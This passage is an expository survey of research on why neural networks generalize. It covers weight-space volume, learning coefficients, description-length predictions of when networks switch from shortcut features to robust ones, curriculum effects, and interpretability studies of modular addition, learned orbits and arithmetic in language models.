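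Their training sets included 250 MNIST digits and 2,500 CIFAR-10 photographs. Across four tasks, the high-entropy states generally did better on new data than networks trained with SGD, as the volume hypothesis predicts. The advantage was greater in narrower networks, according to the version published in April 2026. In one task it faded at a width of 1,000 units, which is a reason to doubt that it extends to the wide networks people use in practice.

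Members of the same group found a larger advantage in networks that fit their training data long before they generalize. Zhang, Shang and colleagues (2025), in *Is Grokking a Computational Glass Relaxation?*, compare training such a network to cooling a liquid so fast that it turns to glass. They argue that gradient methods can trap the network in weights that fit the data but don't generalize.

Pakman and colleagues suspected that the conflicting results came from differences in the amount of training data. They built three convolutional networks whose weights could only be +1 or −1, so measuring volume meant counting weight settings. The base network had 75,958 weights, a deeper one 76,282 and a wider one 151,862. The training sets contained 30, 300 or 600 images from all ten classes of MNIST or Fashion-MNIST, a similar dataset of clothing images.

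Nobody can count through 2^75,958 settings, so they used the Wang-Landau algorithm, which physicists developed to estimate how many states a system has at each energy. The algorithm keeps an estimate g of the number of settings for each combination of training and test accuracy. At each step it proposes flipping a few weights and accepts the change with probability

min(1, g(old) / g(new))

This favours moves towards combinations with a low estimate. After every step, the algorithm multiplies g for the current combination by a factor f greater than 1, which makes a return less likely. Once it has visited all combinations about equally often, it replaces f with its square root and continues. The visits stay equally frequent across combinations only when g is proportional to the true counts, so the estimates converge to that proportion. The longest run took 645 hours.

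Among settings with no training errors, the counts peaked sharply at one test accuracy, which is what guess and check would almost always give. For the base network on MNIST, this accuracy was 28.5% with 30 examples, 66.6% with 300 and 75.0% with 600. Gradient descent reached 58.7%, 83.2% and 88.5%. This table shows gradient descent's lead for all three networks, in percentage points:

| Dataset and network | 30 examples | 300 examples | 600 examples |
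|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, base | 30.2 | 16.6 | 13.5 |
| MNIST, deeper | 25.7 | 8.3 | 12.6 |
| MNIST, wider | 28.6 | 15.4 | 11.9 |
| Fashion-MNIST, base | 27.1 | 14.4 | 9.1 |
| Fashion-MNIST, deeper | 21.2 | 11.3 | 5.4 |
| Fashion-MNIST, wider | 27.8 | 15.5 | 11.5 |

The lead shrank steadily except for the deeper network on MNIST, where it grew again between 300 and 600 examples. That increase may be due to chance, since gradient descent's accuracy varied by 4 to 6 points between runs. When Pakman and colleagues trained on small batches instead of the whole set, the lead also grew slightly between 300 and 600 examples in three of the six cases.

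They conclude that the optimizer's bias matters most when data are scarce and that the architecture matters more as the data grow. The base network's results on MNIST support this. Random guessing is right 10% of the time, and guess and check achieves 38% of gradient descent's improvement over that rate with 30 examples and 83% with 600.

But the lead in percentage points has to shrink as both methods approach 100% accuracy. On MNIST, the base network makes 1.7 times as many errors with guess and check as with gradient descent when given 30 examples. That ratio rises to 2.0 with 300 examples and 2.2 with 600, so gradient descent's relative advantage grew. Guess and check with 600 digits also did worse than gradient descent with 300. On Fashion-MNIST, however, the error ratio fell for all three networks.

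The amount of data can't fully explain the conflict either. Entao Yang's group found that random weights did better than trained ones with 250 MNIST digits, while Pakman's random networks were still well behind with 300. The groups used different networks, and Yang's weights weren't binary. Perhaps more importantly, Yang's group studied networks with a low training loss, while Pakman's group included every network with no training errors. Chiang and colleagues had already found that a lower loss goes with better accuracy on new images, even among networks that fit every training example.

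Pakman and colleagues caution that their networks are small and that binary weights differ from those in ordinary networks. They also regard the volume hypothesis as a consequence of simplicity bias rather than a basic explanation, because whether a function generalizes well depends on the task.

The evidence so far suggests that much of a network's ability to generalize comes from its architecture, and that the optimizer often improves generalization considerably. Networks trained with SGD and Muon also learn different things, which shows that the optimizer matters.

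### What "volume" means when weights are real numbers

The weights with exactly the lowest possible loss usually have no volume at all, just as a line has no area. Singular learning theory, which Sumio Watanabe developed, avoids this problem by allowing a small tolerance ε. Let V(ε) be the share of weight space where the loss is within ε of its minimum. As ε gets smaller,

V(ε) ≈ c · ε^λ · (ln(1/ε))^(m−1)

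The constants c and m affect the result much less than λ, called the learning coefficient. When λ is small, the volume shrinks slowly.

If a model has one weight w and its loss is w², the loss is below ε when w is between −√ε and √ε, so λ = 1/2. With two weights and a loss of a² + b², both weights have to be close to zero, and λ = 1. In general, λ = d/2 when d weights each have to take a particular value.

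Neural networks are different because many settings of the weights can compute the same function. Take the two-weight network that outputs a·b·x, and suppose the correct output is always 0. The loss is proportional to (ab)², so only one of the weights needs to be close to zero. If a and b are between −1 and 1 and the loss is exactly (ab)², then

V(ε) = √ε · (1 + ½ ln(1/ε))

and λ is 1/2 despite the second weight. With a tolerance of one in a million, this region fills 0.8% of the square. The region for a² + b² is about 10,000 times smaller.

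*Compressibility Measures Complexity* (Urdshals, Lau and colleagues, 2025) uses this volume to construct a two-part code. The code describes a function in about log₂(1/V) bits, where V is the share of weight space that computes nearly the same function. When V is large, rough values of the weights are enough to specify the function, so its description is short.

A smaller ε gives a more accurate model but takes more bits to state. For n independent examples, the best tolerance is about 1/n. The total code is then longer than one based on the true probabilities of the data by about

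λ log₂ n bits

plus smaller terms. With a million examples, each unit of λ adds about 20 bits. A model with 1,000 weights that all need particular values has λ = 500 and uses about 10,000 extra bits, while a network of the same size with λ = 50 uses only about 1,000. The theorem holds for large n and assumes that some setting of the weights gives exactly the true probabilities, which is unlikely for real text.

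### Volume in language models

Urdshals and colleagues tested the link between λ and compression on Pythia, a family of open language models with checkpoints from throughout training. They estimated λ near the trained weights of models with up to 6.9 billion weights. They also measured how far they could compress each checkpoint, for example by storing its weights with fewer bits, before its loss rose by a set amount.

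As the theory predicts, checkpoints with a larger λ tended to be harder to compress. When the compression method was storing fewer bits per weight, the relationship was close to linear over much of training. Nobody knows the true λ of a large transformer, so the compression results also provide an independent check on estimates of it.

These measurements cover only the region around each trained model. Testing the volume hypothesis would require comparing that region with all the other weight settings that fit the same text, and current methods can't do this for models with billions of weights.

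Random guessing can still work if it starts from a trained language model. Gan and Isola (2026), in *Neural Thickets*, added small random numbers to the weights of Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 32 billion weights. In larger models, a larger share of these changes raised accuracy on a task by at least a given margin. Most of the improved models did better on one task but worse on others.

Gan and Isola then tried many random changes to the weights, 5,000 in one test, kept the 50 best and combined the resulting models' answers by vote. On models of up to 8 billion weights, this mostly matched or beat standard methods for further training a finished model, with the same amount of training compute. The vote takes 50 times as much compute per answer, and part of the improvement came from better-formatted answers.

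To find out why guessing weights worked, the researchers trained a small network to predict how a curve continues, then tested 1,000 random changes to its weights on a straight line. When the network was untrained, the changes hardly affected its predictions. When it had been trained on waves, lines and several other shapes, the changes produced many different continuations, some close to the correct one. When it had been trained only on lines, it was already nearly perfect, and guessing couldn't improve it. All three versions had the same architecture, so the useful weights near a trained model must depend on what it learned from its data.

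## Can description length predict which feature a network will use?

Most photographs of ducks have water in them. A network that sorts pictures into water birds and land birds can do well by detecting the water and ignoring the bird, but it will then misclassify a duck on a lawn. The water is a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in training but not when conditions change.

If networks favour short descriptions, researchers should be able to predict whether a network will rely on the water or the bird. For the digits with a bright pixel, knowing the optimizer wasn't enough to predict which feature the network would use, because the result depended on how bright the pixel was.

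### The feature that networks ignored

In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) built artificial data in which each example had one simple feature and 49 complicated ones. The simple feature, called "linear", was between 0.1 and 1 for one class and between −1 and −0.1 for the other, so a single threshold separated the classes. Each complicated feature was a "slab", whose values fell into five bands that alternated between the classes, so separating them took four thresholds. They measured a feature's simplicity by the number of straight pieces in the boundary it requires, which is one for the linear feature and four for a slab.

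Any one of these features predicts the label perfectly. Shah and colleagues shuffled a feature's values among the test examples to find out whether a trained network used it. Shuffling the linear feature reduced accuracy to chance, while shuffling all the slabs at once did not change it. Yet the same networks learned the slabs and reached 100% accuracy when the linear feature was missing from the training data.

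Next, they made the linear feature less reliable. For a tenth of the examples, its value fell between −0.1 and 0.1 regardless of class, which limits a linear rule to 95% accuracy. Slabs with seven bands still allowed 100% accuracy. The networks relied on the linear feature anyway and got about 95% of new examples right. They also fitted at least 98% of the training examples, so they had apparently memorized many that the linear rule gets wrong.

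*Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (Morwani, Batra and colleagues, 2023) points out that such studies use partly artificial data because "feature" has no general definition. Counting straight pieces also only ranks the features, and doesn't predict how unreliable a simple feature has to be, or how much data it takes, before a network switches to a better one.

### When a longer rule becomes the cheaper one

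*A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* measures simplicity in bits instead, using the two-part code. For someone who already has the inputs, the N training labels cost L(p) bits for stating a rule p, plus an average of H + D(p) bits for each label given that rule. H is the randomness that no rule can remove, and D(p) is the excess, the extra bits per example that a rule costs because its probabilities differ from the true ones. H is the same for every rule, so the cheapest rule is the one with the smallest

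L(p) + N × D(p)

The length counts once and the excess counts for every example, so the cheapest rule can change as N grows. Two rules cost the same when

N = (L₂ − L₁) / (D₁ − D₂)

In a made-up example, a shortcut takes 1,000 bits to describe and has an excess of 0.10 bits per example, while a robust rule takes 11,000 bits and has an excess of 0.02. The shortcut has the shorter total description up to 10,000 / 0.08 = 125,000 examples, and the robust rule has the shorter one beyond that.

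| Training examples | Cost with the shortcut | Cost with the robust rule |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 2,000 bits | 11,200 bits |
| 125,000 | 13,500 bits | 13,500 bits |
| 1,000,000 | 101,000 bits | 31,000 bits |

(With fewer than about 1,100 examples, memorizing the labels at 1 bit each would be cheaper than either rule.)

If the shortcut fits the training data as well as the robust rule does, the denominator is zero and no amount of data causes a switch to the robust rule. This was the case in Shah's first experiment, where the linear feature and the slabs both predicted the labels perfectly.

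In the second experiment, one label in ten was random given the linear feature, which adds 0.1 bits per example to the description. A learner that follows the formula should eventually switch to the slabs to avoid those extra bits. If a network can learn the slabs alone from n examples, describing the slab rule takes at most about n bits, so the switch should come by about 10n examples. A training set can therefore be large enough for a network to learn the slabs but still up to ten times too small for them to give the shorter description.

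### Digits with colours and watermarks

The researchers tested the formula on small images of handwritten digits, each coloured red or green. The network had to decide whether the digit was 5 or higher. The images came from two "environments". In one, high digits were red and low digits were green, and in the other the colours were reversed.

In the first scenario, a quarter of the images came from one environment and the rest from the other. Colour then predicts the label for 75% of the images, and the digit's shape predicts it for all of them. A rule based on colour has an excess of at least 0.81 bits per image, but it is much easier to learn.

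In the second scenario, the two environments were equally common, so colour was useless by itself. The label also disagreed with the digit in 15% of the images, so the best rule based on shape had an excess of 0.61 bits. But each image had a watermark, a column of 32 pixels showing one of 50 random patterns specific to its environment. A network that memorized all 100 patterns could tell which environment an image came from, and therefore what its colour meant, and get every label right.

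To estimate L(p) for each rule, they shuffled the features the rule doesn't use, trained new networks on larger and larger sets of these images, and added up the bits the networks absorbed, using prequential coding. To estimate the bits needed to encode each example, they measured the loss on the original images. They also included partly trained networks as candidates, since a network that has learned only the rough shapes of digits has a shorter description and a higher loss. The formula's prediction for each N is the candidate with the lowest total.

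They compared these predictions with networks trained on the original images, where all the features were available at once. Each network had two hidden layers of 256 units. For every training-set size, they shuffled one feature at a time in the test images and measured how much accuracy dropped. The observed switching point was the training-set size at which one feature's drop exceeded the other's.

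The predicted switching points were close to the observed ones, and the two had a correlation of 0.976. The correlation alone would not show that they were close, because it would be just as high if every prediction were too large by the same factor. The networks switched to shape earlier when colour was less reliable, and to the watermarks later when the banks held more of them.

This is better evidence than most for the compression account, because the description lengths came from experiments in which the features never competed. The researchers didn't adjust those lengths to match the observed switches.

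### How more data can make a network less robust

In the first scenario, more data helped because it made the networks switch from colour to shape. In the second, reliance on shape peaked at intermediate amounts of data, then fell as the networks began to use the watermarks. A network that relies on watermarks does better on images from the same source but can fail on images from a new environment, where the shape rule would still work.

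Suppose the made-up example has a third rule, which takes 61,000 bits and has no excess on the training data, but depends on a cue that is missing outside that data. Its total description becomes shorter than the robust rule's at 50,000 / 0.02 = 2.5 million examples. The robust rule therefore has the shortest total description only between 125,000 and 2.5 million examples, a range that the paper calls the robustness window. If the third rule took only 12,000 bits, there would be no window, because the learner would switch directly from the shortcut to the third rule at 110,000 examples.

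The paper suggests that limiting the amount of training data can therefore act as a form of regularization. This is hard to use in practice because one would need to know where the window is. More varied data is probably a safer defense against simple shortcuts. For example, if photographs of ducks on lawns raised the shortcut's excess from 0.10 to 0.22 bits, the switch to the robust rule would come at 50,000 examples instead of 125,000.

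A similar reversal can happen during training. In *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers on sequences of balls drawn from urns, each with its own mix of ball types. A model can memorize the mixes of the training urns, or it can estimate the mix from the balls drawn so far, which also works for new urns. With a moderate number of urns, the transformers first learned to estimate and later switched to memorizing, which made them worse on new urns. The more urns there were, the later they switched.

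Wurgaft and colleagues closely predicted the models' outputs with a formula that trades each strategy's loss against its complexity. This is a weaker test than the one with digits because they fitted three constants to the models' behaviour, although the formula also worked under conditions they hadn't used for fitting.

### Teaching the rule before the exceptions

The formula depends on the number of examples but not on their order. *Curriculum unlearning in humans and neural networks* (Rubruck, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) showed that order matters for both people and networks. In the study, 207 people learned over 240 trials to sort eight drawings of bugs into good and bad. One feature, such as the wings, gave the right answer for six of the bugs, and the other two were exceptions. The researchers also trained 207 small networks, each on the sequence that one of the people had seen.

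When the mix of bugs stayed constant, both people and networks tended to learn the simple rule before the exceptions. People got 44% of the exceptions right in the first 48 trials, and the networks' average fell to the same level after about 70 trials. Guessing would give 50%, and following the simple rule would give 0%.

In two other groups, the exceptions became either more common or less common as training went on, though the total number of exceptions stayed the same. This table shows how many learners were using the rule with both exceptions at the end:

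| Order of training | People | Networks |
|---|---|---|
| Simple rule first | 65.3% | 51.4% |
| Constant mix | 44.4% | 41.3% |
| Exceptions first | 19.4% | 29.2% |

Starting with the simple rule, rather than a constant mix, raised the networks' accuracy on exceptions by 7.1 percentage points but lowered it on the other bugs by 2.4 points. People improved on both. When every network finished with the same balanced block of trials, the loss disappeared and more than half of the gain remained.

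A two-part code for the 240 trials has the same length in any order, so it can't explain these differences. It also predicts that the networks will switch from the simple rule to the rule with exceptions much earlier than they do. Picking out two exceptions from eight bugs takes 4.8 bits, and the simple rule alone uses 0.81 extra bits per trial, so adding the exceptions should shorten the total code after six trials. With a constant mix, the networks typically took 144 trials to get 60% of the exceptions right. A rule's code length must therefore depend on the learner and on what it has already learned.

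A second experiment, with 1,027 people, supports this. Before the main task, they learned to sort a different set of bugs, using a rule based on either one feature or a combination of two. Among people who had learned the one-feature rule, starting the main task with the simple rule raised the share who mastered the exceptions from 41.7% to 78.8%. Among those who had learned the two-feature rule, it raised the share from 51.4% to 73.4%.

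The networks showed the same pattern. After training on the one-feature rule, they represented all eight bugs along almost a single dimension, so they then had to recover the differences that define the exceptions. When the researchers kept the hidden layer fixed, the earlier training no longer affected how much the order helped.

The networks resemble people partly because Rubruck and colleagues chose the networks' learning rate and noise level to match the human results. But the networks' gain on exceptions didn't depend on this choice, since it appeared in 34 of the 35 settings they tried. They also note that curricula often do little for networks in ordinary supervised training.

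### Limits of the prediction

The formula can only compare rules that someone has thought of. The researchers knew all the useful features of the digit images because they had put them there. For photographs or web text, nobody has a complete list, and the rule with the shortest description may be missing from it.

Networks can also use more than one feature at once. Each candidate rule in the digit test used separate features, so the formula predicts a sudden switch. But the trained networks switched gradually and used both features near the switching point. With dozens of partly reliable features, there may be no clear switching point to predict.

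The description lengths also come from training the same kind of network whose behaviour they are meant to predict. Like other prequential lengths, they may depend more on how quickly a network learns a rule than on how long the rule is, and they may change with the architecture or the optimizer. Measuring them takes many training runs from scratch, which is why the researchers used a small network and simple images.

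A single score for a model's overall simplicity bias wouldn't be a good substitute. In *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks*, Chang, Wang and Sun (2025) adjusted the strength of this bias in CLIP, a family of OpenAI models that match images with text. They measured the bias by how much more the models responded to coarse patterns than to fine detail. A stronger bias tended to improve accuracy on images from changed conditions, but models with a weaker bias were more accurate on images altered to fool them. An earlier measure of simplicity barely changed when they adjusted the bias.

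### What a test on a language model would need

Lovering, Jha and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models*, tested a related idea on BERT, T5, RoBERTa and GPT-2. They took these already trained language models and trained them further, or fine-tuned them, to recognize grammatical sentences. Each of their 20 datasets had a true feature, such as the verb agreeing with its subject, and a shortcut feature, such as a singular noun just before the verb. They used description length to measure how hard each feature was to learn, and varied the share of training sentences in which the shortcut appeared without the true feature. When the true feature was easier to learn relative to the shortcut, the models needed fewer of these counterexamples to stop relying on the shortcut.

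Prequential coding can greatly overestimate description length because it works badly while a network has seen few examples. In a preliminary test on sequences of numbers, the estimate for the rule "the first number equals the last" was 398,000 bits, about twice what it takes to write out the 200,000 yes-or-no labels.

In *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features*, Cruz, Pona and colleagues (2023) found a similar pattern when they trained GPT-2 with rewards for writing positive or negative film reviews. For three features of increasing difficulty, the model needed counterexamples in 1%, 5% and 50% of the training data before it stopped following the shortcut. Both studies predict which features need more counterexamples, but not how much data will make a model switch.

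An experiment from March 2026 shows how easily such a test can mislead. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, trained transformers on mathematical problems that each appeared once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. The wrong solutions followed a rule that added a constant from a table to a product. A longer table takes more bits to describe, so a preference for short descriptions might favour the correct answer more as the table grows. These are the shares of probability that a model with 86 million weights gave to the correct answer, where 50% means no preference:

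| Constants in the table | 1 | 4 | 16 | 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compared with the wrong answer in the training data | 55.6% | 60.7% | 67.2% | 71.8% |
| Compared with every wrong answer the table allows | 55.6% | 51.9% | 52.6% | 51.3% |

The second row adds up the probabilities of all the wrong answers, and there the preference doesn't grow with the table. The first row seems to confirm the prediction because a model that hasn't learned which constant to use spreads its probability over several wrong answers, so each one looks unlikely.

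Whether the model could learn to predict the wrong answer did matter. In models with 418 million to 3.08 billion weights, the correct answer's share was about 55 to 57% when the errors were random, and 43 to 45% when one visible digit determined which constant to add. A predictable error also takes less space for a network to store, so this result doesn't rule out a role for compression. It also doesn't test the crossover formula directly, because every problem appeared with both answers. Neither rule could fit the data alone, so a model had to learn both.

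To test the formula, researchers would need two rules that agree on most of the training data, and cases where they disagree. They would have to measure each rule's description length starting from the same pretrained model as in the main experiment, because pretraining may already have shortened one of them. They would then publish the dataset size at which they predict the model will switch rules, fine-tune copies of the model on datasets well below and well above that size, and count wrong answers of every form.

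Retraining a large model from scratch for every dataset size would take too much compute. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* describes a way to measure the absorbed bits using only the losses from the first pass of fine-tuning and the finished model's loss on new examples. Some of the early bits may reflect learning the answer format, so both rules should use the same format. Rules that apply only to rare inputs add little to the total, so the datasets would also need enough cases where each rule matters.

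The best test would be to measure the features' description lengths on a small model and use them to predict when a larger model switches from one feature to another. If the description lengths only give correct predictions for the model they were measured on, one would have to train a large model to find out what it will learn.

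## Do networks find the short rule behind their data?

A few lines of code can add whole numbers of any length, and Newton's law of gravitation is a single formula. Either can generate unlimited data. If training favours short descriptions, we might expect a network trained on such data to learn the rule itself. Researchers have tested this by examining the computations inside trained networks and by giving the networks new tasks that are easy for anyone who knows the rule.

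### Simple programs and simple functions

Many researchers who study the inner workings of networks think deep learning is a practical form of program synthesis, the search for a program that fits a set of examples. They think gradient descent ends up with roughly what Solomonoff's method would favour, a short program that explains the data, without trying programs one by one.

Every network is a program in the trivial sense that a computer can run it, so the hypothesis needs a narrower definition of "program". Its supporters mean a solution built from simple steps, each using only a few inputs or earlier results. They compare the architecture to a programmable chip, a uniform grid of components that an engineer configures into a circuit. The chip's configuration files are all the same length, but some of the resulting circuits are much simpler than others.

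A program in this sense is different from the function it computes. For example, a table of sums and a procedure for adding can give identical answers. Supporters argue that this difference matters during training, which seems right, though others object that two programs that compute the same function do equally well on new inputs. A function's Kolmogorov complexity depends on the shortest program that computes it, but gradient descent only works on the network's current weights. Two networks with different weights can compute the same function, then end up computing different functions after further training on another task.

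Some of the evidence comes from image networks. In 2020, Olah and colleagues traced the connections inside an Inception network and found a car detector that combines the outputs of detectors for wheels, windows and car bodies. Detectors for simple edges feed into many such combinations, much as programs reuse subroutines. Supporters also point to the random-label experiment, but it fits every account based on simplicity, so it doesn't favour this one.

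They also argue from approximation theory. To approximate arbitrary smooth functions of d variables with error ε, a network needs on the order of ε^(−d/r) weights, where r measures smoothness. With 100 variables, r = 2 and an error of 0.1, that is 10^50 weights. Real tasks must therefore have special structure. A good candidate is that they can be solved in small steps, because a network of moderate size can imitate any logic circuit of moderate size. This explains how a network can represent a program that works in small steps, but not why gradient descent would find it.

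Nobody has precisely defined the program inside a network. Weights can vary continuously, so if they change gradually from running one program to running another, there is no obvious point where the program changes. Without a definition, it is hard to measure how long a network's program is.

### A network that learned modular addition

The best example so far is a small transformer that learned to add two numbers modulo 113, which means keeping only the remainder after dividing the sum by 113. In 2022, Power and colleagues found that networks trained on tasks like this can suddenly generalize long after memorizing their training data, which is called grokking. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues worked out what such a network computes.

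The network trained on about 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. It soon got all of those right but did no better than chance on the rest. Much later, its accuracy on the remaining pairs rose to nearly 100% within a few thousand steps.

The network had learned to turn addition into rotation. To add 5 and 4 modulo 7, for example, the method places the numbers 0 to 6 evenly around a circle, 51.4° apart, which puts 5 at 257.1° and 4 at 205.7°. The angles add up to 462.9°, and subtracting a full turn leaves 102.9°. That is the position of 2, the remainder when 9 is divided by 7.

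The network stores the cosine and sine of each number's angle and combines them using two formulas from school trigonometry:

cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

sin(x + y) = sin x cos y + cos x sin y

The cosine and sine are −0.223 and −0.975 for 5, and −0.901 and −0.434 for 4. The formulas give −0.223 and 0.975, which is the point at 102.9°. The network then scores every possible answer by the cosine of the angle between that answer and this point. It does the same on other circles, where each number's angle is a multiple of its angle on the first, and adds up the scores:

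| Possible answer | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First circle | −0.22 | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 |
| Circle with doubled angles | −0.90 | −0.22 | 1.00 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Total | −1.12 | 0.40 | 2.00 | 0.40 | −1.12 | −0.28 | −0.28 |

The right answer scores 1 on every circle, while the scores of wrong answers partly cancel out across circles. With a modulus of 113, the best wrong answer on any single circle scores 0.998, so the network needs several circles to separate it clearly from the right one. Nanda's networks used three to eight circles, according to *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025).

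Nanda and colleagues divide training into three phases. The network first memorizes the training pairs, then builds the rotation method alongside the memorized answers, and finally removes the memorized answers. The weights change gradually, but accuracy jumps only in the last phase. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) explains that the memorized answers drown out the general method until then.

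The training loss is already close to zero by the end of the first phase, so fitting the data creates little further pressure towards rotation. The preference for rotation probably comes from weight decay, which favours whichever solution needs smaller weights. Writing out the answers to the training pairs would take about 26,000 bits, far more than describing the rotation method.

So a network can learn a short general method even when a long list of answers would fit the training data equally well. The method is still longer than the shortest program for the job, which adds, divides and keeps the remainder. Networks also don't all learn the same version of the method. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm* mentions that changing the training settings can produce different circuits, though it proposes a more abstract algorithm that they share.

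Networks that learned modular multiplication do it by adding exponents on a circle. Modulo 7, for example, every number from 1 to 6 is a power of 3, and the powers repeat every six steps. Since 4 is 3⁴ and 5 is 3⁵, their product is 3⁹, which equals 3³, or 6. These networks had seemed to be a counterexample to the idea that networks find short rules, because they appeared to use every possible frequency. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) found that researchers had been analysing them with mathematics suited to adding the numbers themselves, and that their weights look orderly when analysed in terms of exponents.

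A network that looks messy may therefore still contain a short program. But if supporters can explain away every messy network this way, the hypothesis is hard to test just by inspecting networks.

### Planetary orbits without Newton's law

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested what a network does with its knowledge instead. They generated 10 million sequences, each showing a different solar system with one to ten planets. Half recorded positions every week and the other half every six months. They trained a transformer with 109 million weights on these sequences, 20 billion tokens in total, to predict the next positions. Its squared error one step ahead was about 6,000 times smaller than the error from repeating the last position, and it could continue an orbit accurately for 100 steps.

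If the network had worked out Newton's law, it should have been easy to teach it to output gravitational forces. Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned it on our own solar system, supplying the true force at 1% of the points, and its predictions for the rest were poor. They then fine-tuned it on the strength of the force in thousands of systems with one planet each. Symbolic regression, a search for a formula that fits a set of numbers, gave a different law for each of five samples of its predictions:

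| Sample | Force is proportional to |
|---|---|
| Newton's law | m₁m₂ / r² |
| 1 | (sin(1/sin(r − 0.24)) + 1.45) / (1/r + m₂) |
| 2 | cos(cos(2.19 m₁)) |
| 3 | cos(sin(0.48/m₁)) |
| 4 | sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁) |
| 5 | cos(cos(e^(m₂))) |

Here m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the two bodies and r is the distance between them. A simple model that received the true masses, positions and velocities passed the same test, and the search recovered Newton's law from its predictions every time.

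That comparison is somewhat unfair to the transformer, which was trained only on positions before fine-tuning. The force on a planet depends on its mass, but light and heavier planets follow almost the same orbit around a star, so those positions contained almost no information about mass. Vafa and colleagues partly made up for this by giving the transformer two forces from each test system during fine-tuning. They also trained another transformer on pairs of bodies with more similar masses, and the formula search again produced nonsense.

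In a broader version of the test, the researchers fine-tuned the network on 100 small datasets to predict simple functions of the masses, relative positions and velocities instead of forces. A network that relied on these quantities should have given similar answers for similar physical states. This network often gave different answers for similar states, and similar answers for very different ones.

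The failure is real, but Newton's law may not have been the short rule behind these data. The planets didn't affect each other, and Vafa and colleagues computed each orbit by solving Kepler's equation, which gives a planet's position on its ellipse at any time. A network that had learned to fit ellipses would have found the procedure that generated its data but might still have failed every test about forces.

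### Shortening the network's memory

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, looked for the cause of the failure. Vafa's transformer read each coordinate as one of 7,000 tokens, and each token had its own list of 768 numbers, random at first. The code didn't specify that tokens 3,500 and 3,501 stood for neighboring positions, so the network had to learn the layout of space from data. Liu and colleagues found that it had learned this layout only roughly. A circular orbit came out as four blurred clusters. Without accurate distances, they argue, the network couldn't have worked out a force that depends on distance.

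They switched to ordinary numerical coordinates and added noise to the positions during training, so that the network learned to cope with its own small errors. They also varied the context length, the number of past positions the network could use. For a short time step Δt, Newton's law only needs the last two:

next ≈ 2 × current − previous − Δt² · GM · current / r³

Each position here is a vector measured from the sun, r is the planet's current distance, and GM is the sun's mass times the gravitational constant. To see what the networks had learned, Liu and colleagues tried to read off forces and the properties of the ellipse from internal signals with a linear formula. A score of 1 means that this works perfectly:

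| Past positions available | Forces | Properties of the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | 0.998 |

The network seemed to fit an ellipse and continue along it when it had 100 positions, but to calculate forces when the experimenters gave it only two, which are too few to fit an ellipse. The ellipse version made more accurate predictions. Liu and colleagues explain that a curve fitted to many points is less sensitive to noise than a calculation from the last two. That accuracy would explain why training favored ellipses when the network had enough positions to fit one.

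The force result also follows partly from the setup. Rearranging the formula above gives a force per unit of mass of roughly (2 × current − previous − next) / Δt², up to its sign. A network that holds two positions and accurately predicts the third therefore already has almost everything a linear formula needs to recover the two components of the force. Liu and colleagues also used the same solar mass in every orbit and didn't repeat Vafa's fine-tuning tests, so it's unclear whether the short-memory network could apply Newton's law to a new problem.

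### Arithmetic by many partial rules

Language models are trained on many sums, but there is evidence that they don't add the way people learn to at school. Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, examined four models, Llama3-8B, Llama3-70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J, on problems such as 226 − 68. In Llama3-8B, about 200 neurons (1.5%) in each of the later layers were enough to get most answers right.

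Most of these neurons followed simple partial rules. One became active when the result of a subtraction was between 150 and 180, and raised the scores of numbers in that range. Others responded to even numbers, to particular digits or to the size of one of the inputs. A few of these rules together can give the answer, though none does alone. If one rule favours 150 to 180, another favours numbers ending in 8, and a third favours 155 to 165, then 158 gets the highest score.

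When Nikankin and colleagues switched off the neurons for one kind of rule at a time, accuracy on the problems covered by that rule fell from 95% by an average of 29 percentage points. When they chose the neurons to fit each problem, switching off 25 per layer brought accuracy close to zero. In Pythia's checkpoints, they found that the partial rules built up steadily from early in training. They found no sign that a general algorithm replaced these rules, the way rotation replaced memorized sums in Nanda's network.

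However, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found that GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B represent each number from 0 to 99 by its size and its position on four circles, which repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100. To add two numbers, the models combine these positions much as the network for modular addition does. When the researchers replaced a number's internal signal with a reconstruction from only nine quantities, the reconstruction had 86% of the original signal's effect on the answer. For multiplication by 1.5, the figure was 66%.

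These two accounts may describe the same thing. A neuron that responds to even results could depend on the circle that repeats every 2, and one that responds to a range could depend on the number's size. Kantamneni and Tegmark were able to describe the activity of individual neurons in these terms. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) also found more organization than a loose collection of rules would suggest, with separate groups of neurons for the units, tens and hundreds. But even an organized method can be unreliable. When adding two numbers below 100, GPT-J was right only 80.5% of the time, and Llama3.1-8B was right 98.0% of the time.

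Later work extended these results to other formats and longer numbers. In *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026) found that three Llama-3 models use many of the same neurons for a sum whether it appears in symbols, Python code or a word problem. When a model solved a sum in one format and failed in another, copying the activity of these neurons from the successful attempt to the failed one corrected more than 97% of the failures in addition and subtraction. So the models reuse their partial rules across formats, as one would expect of a program.

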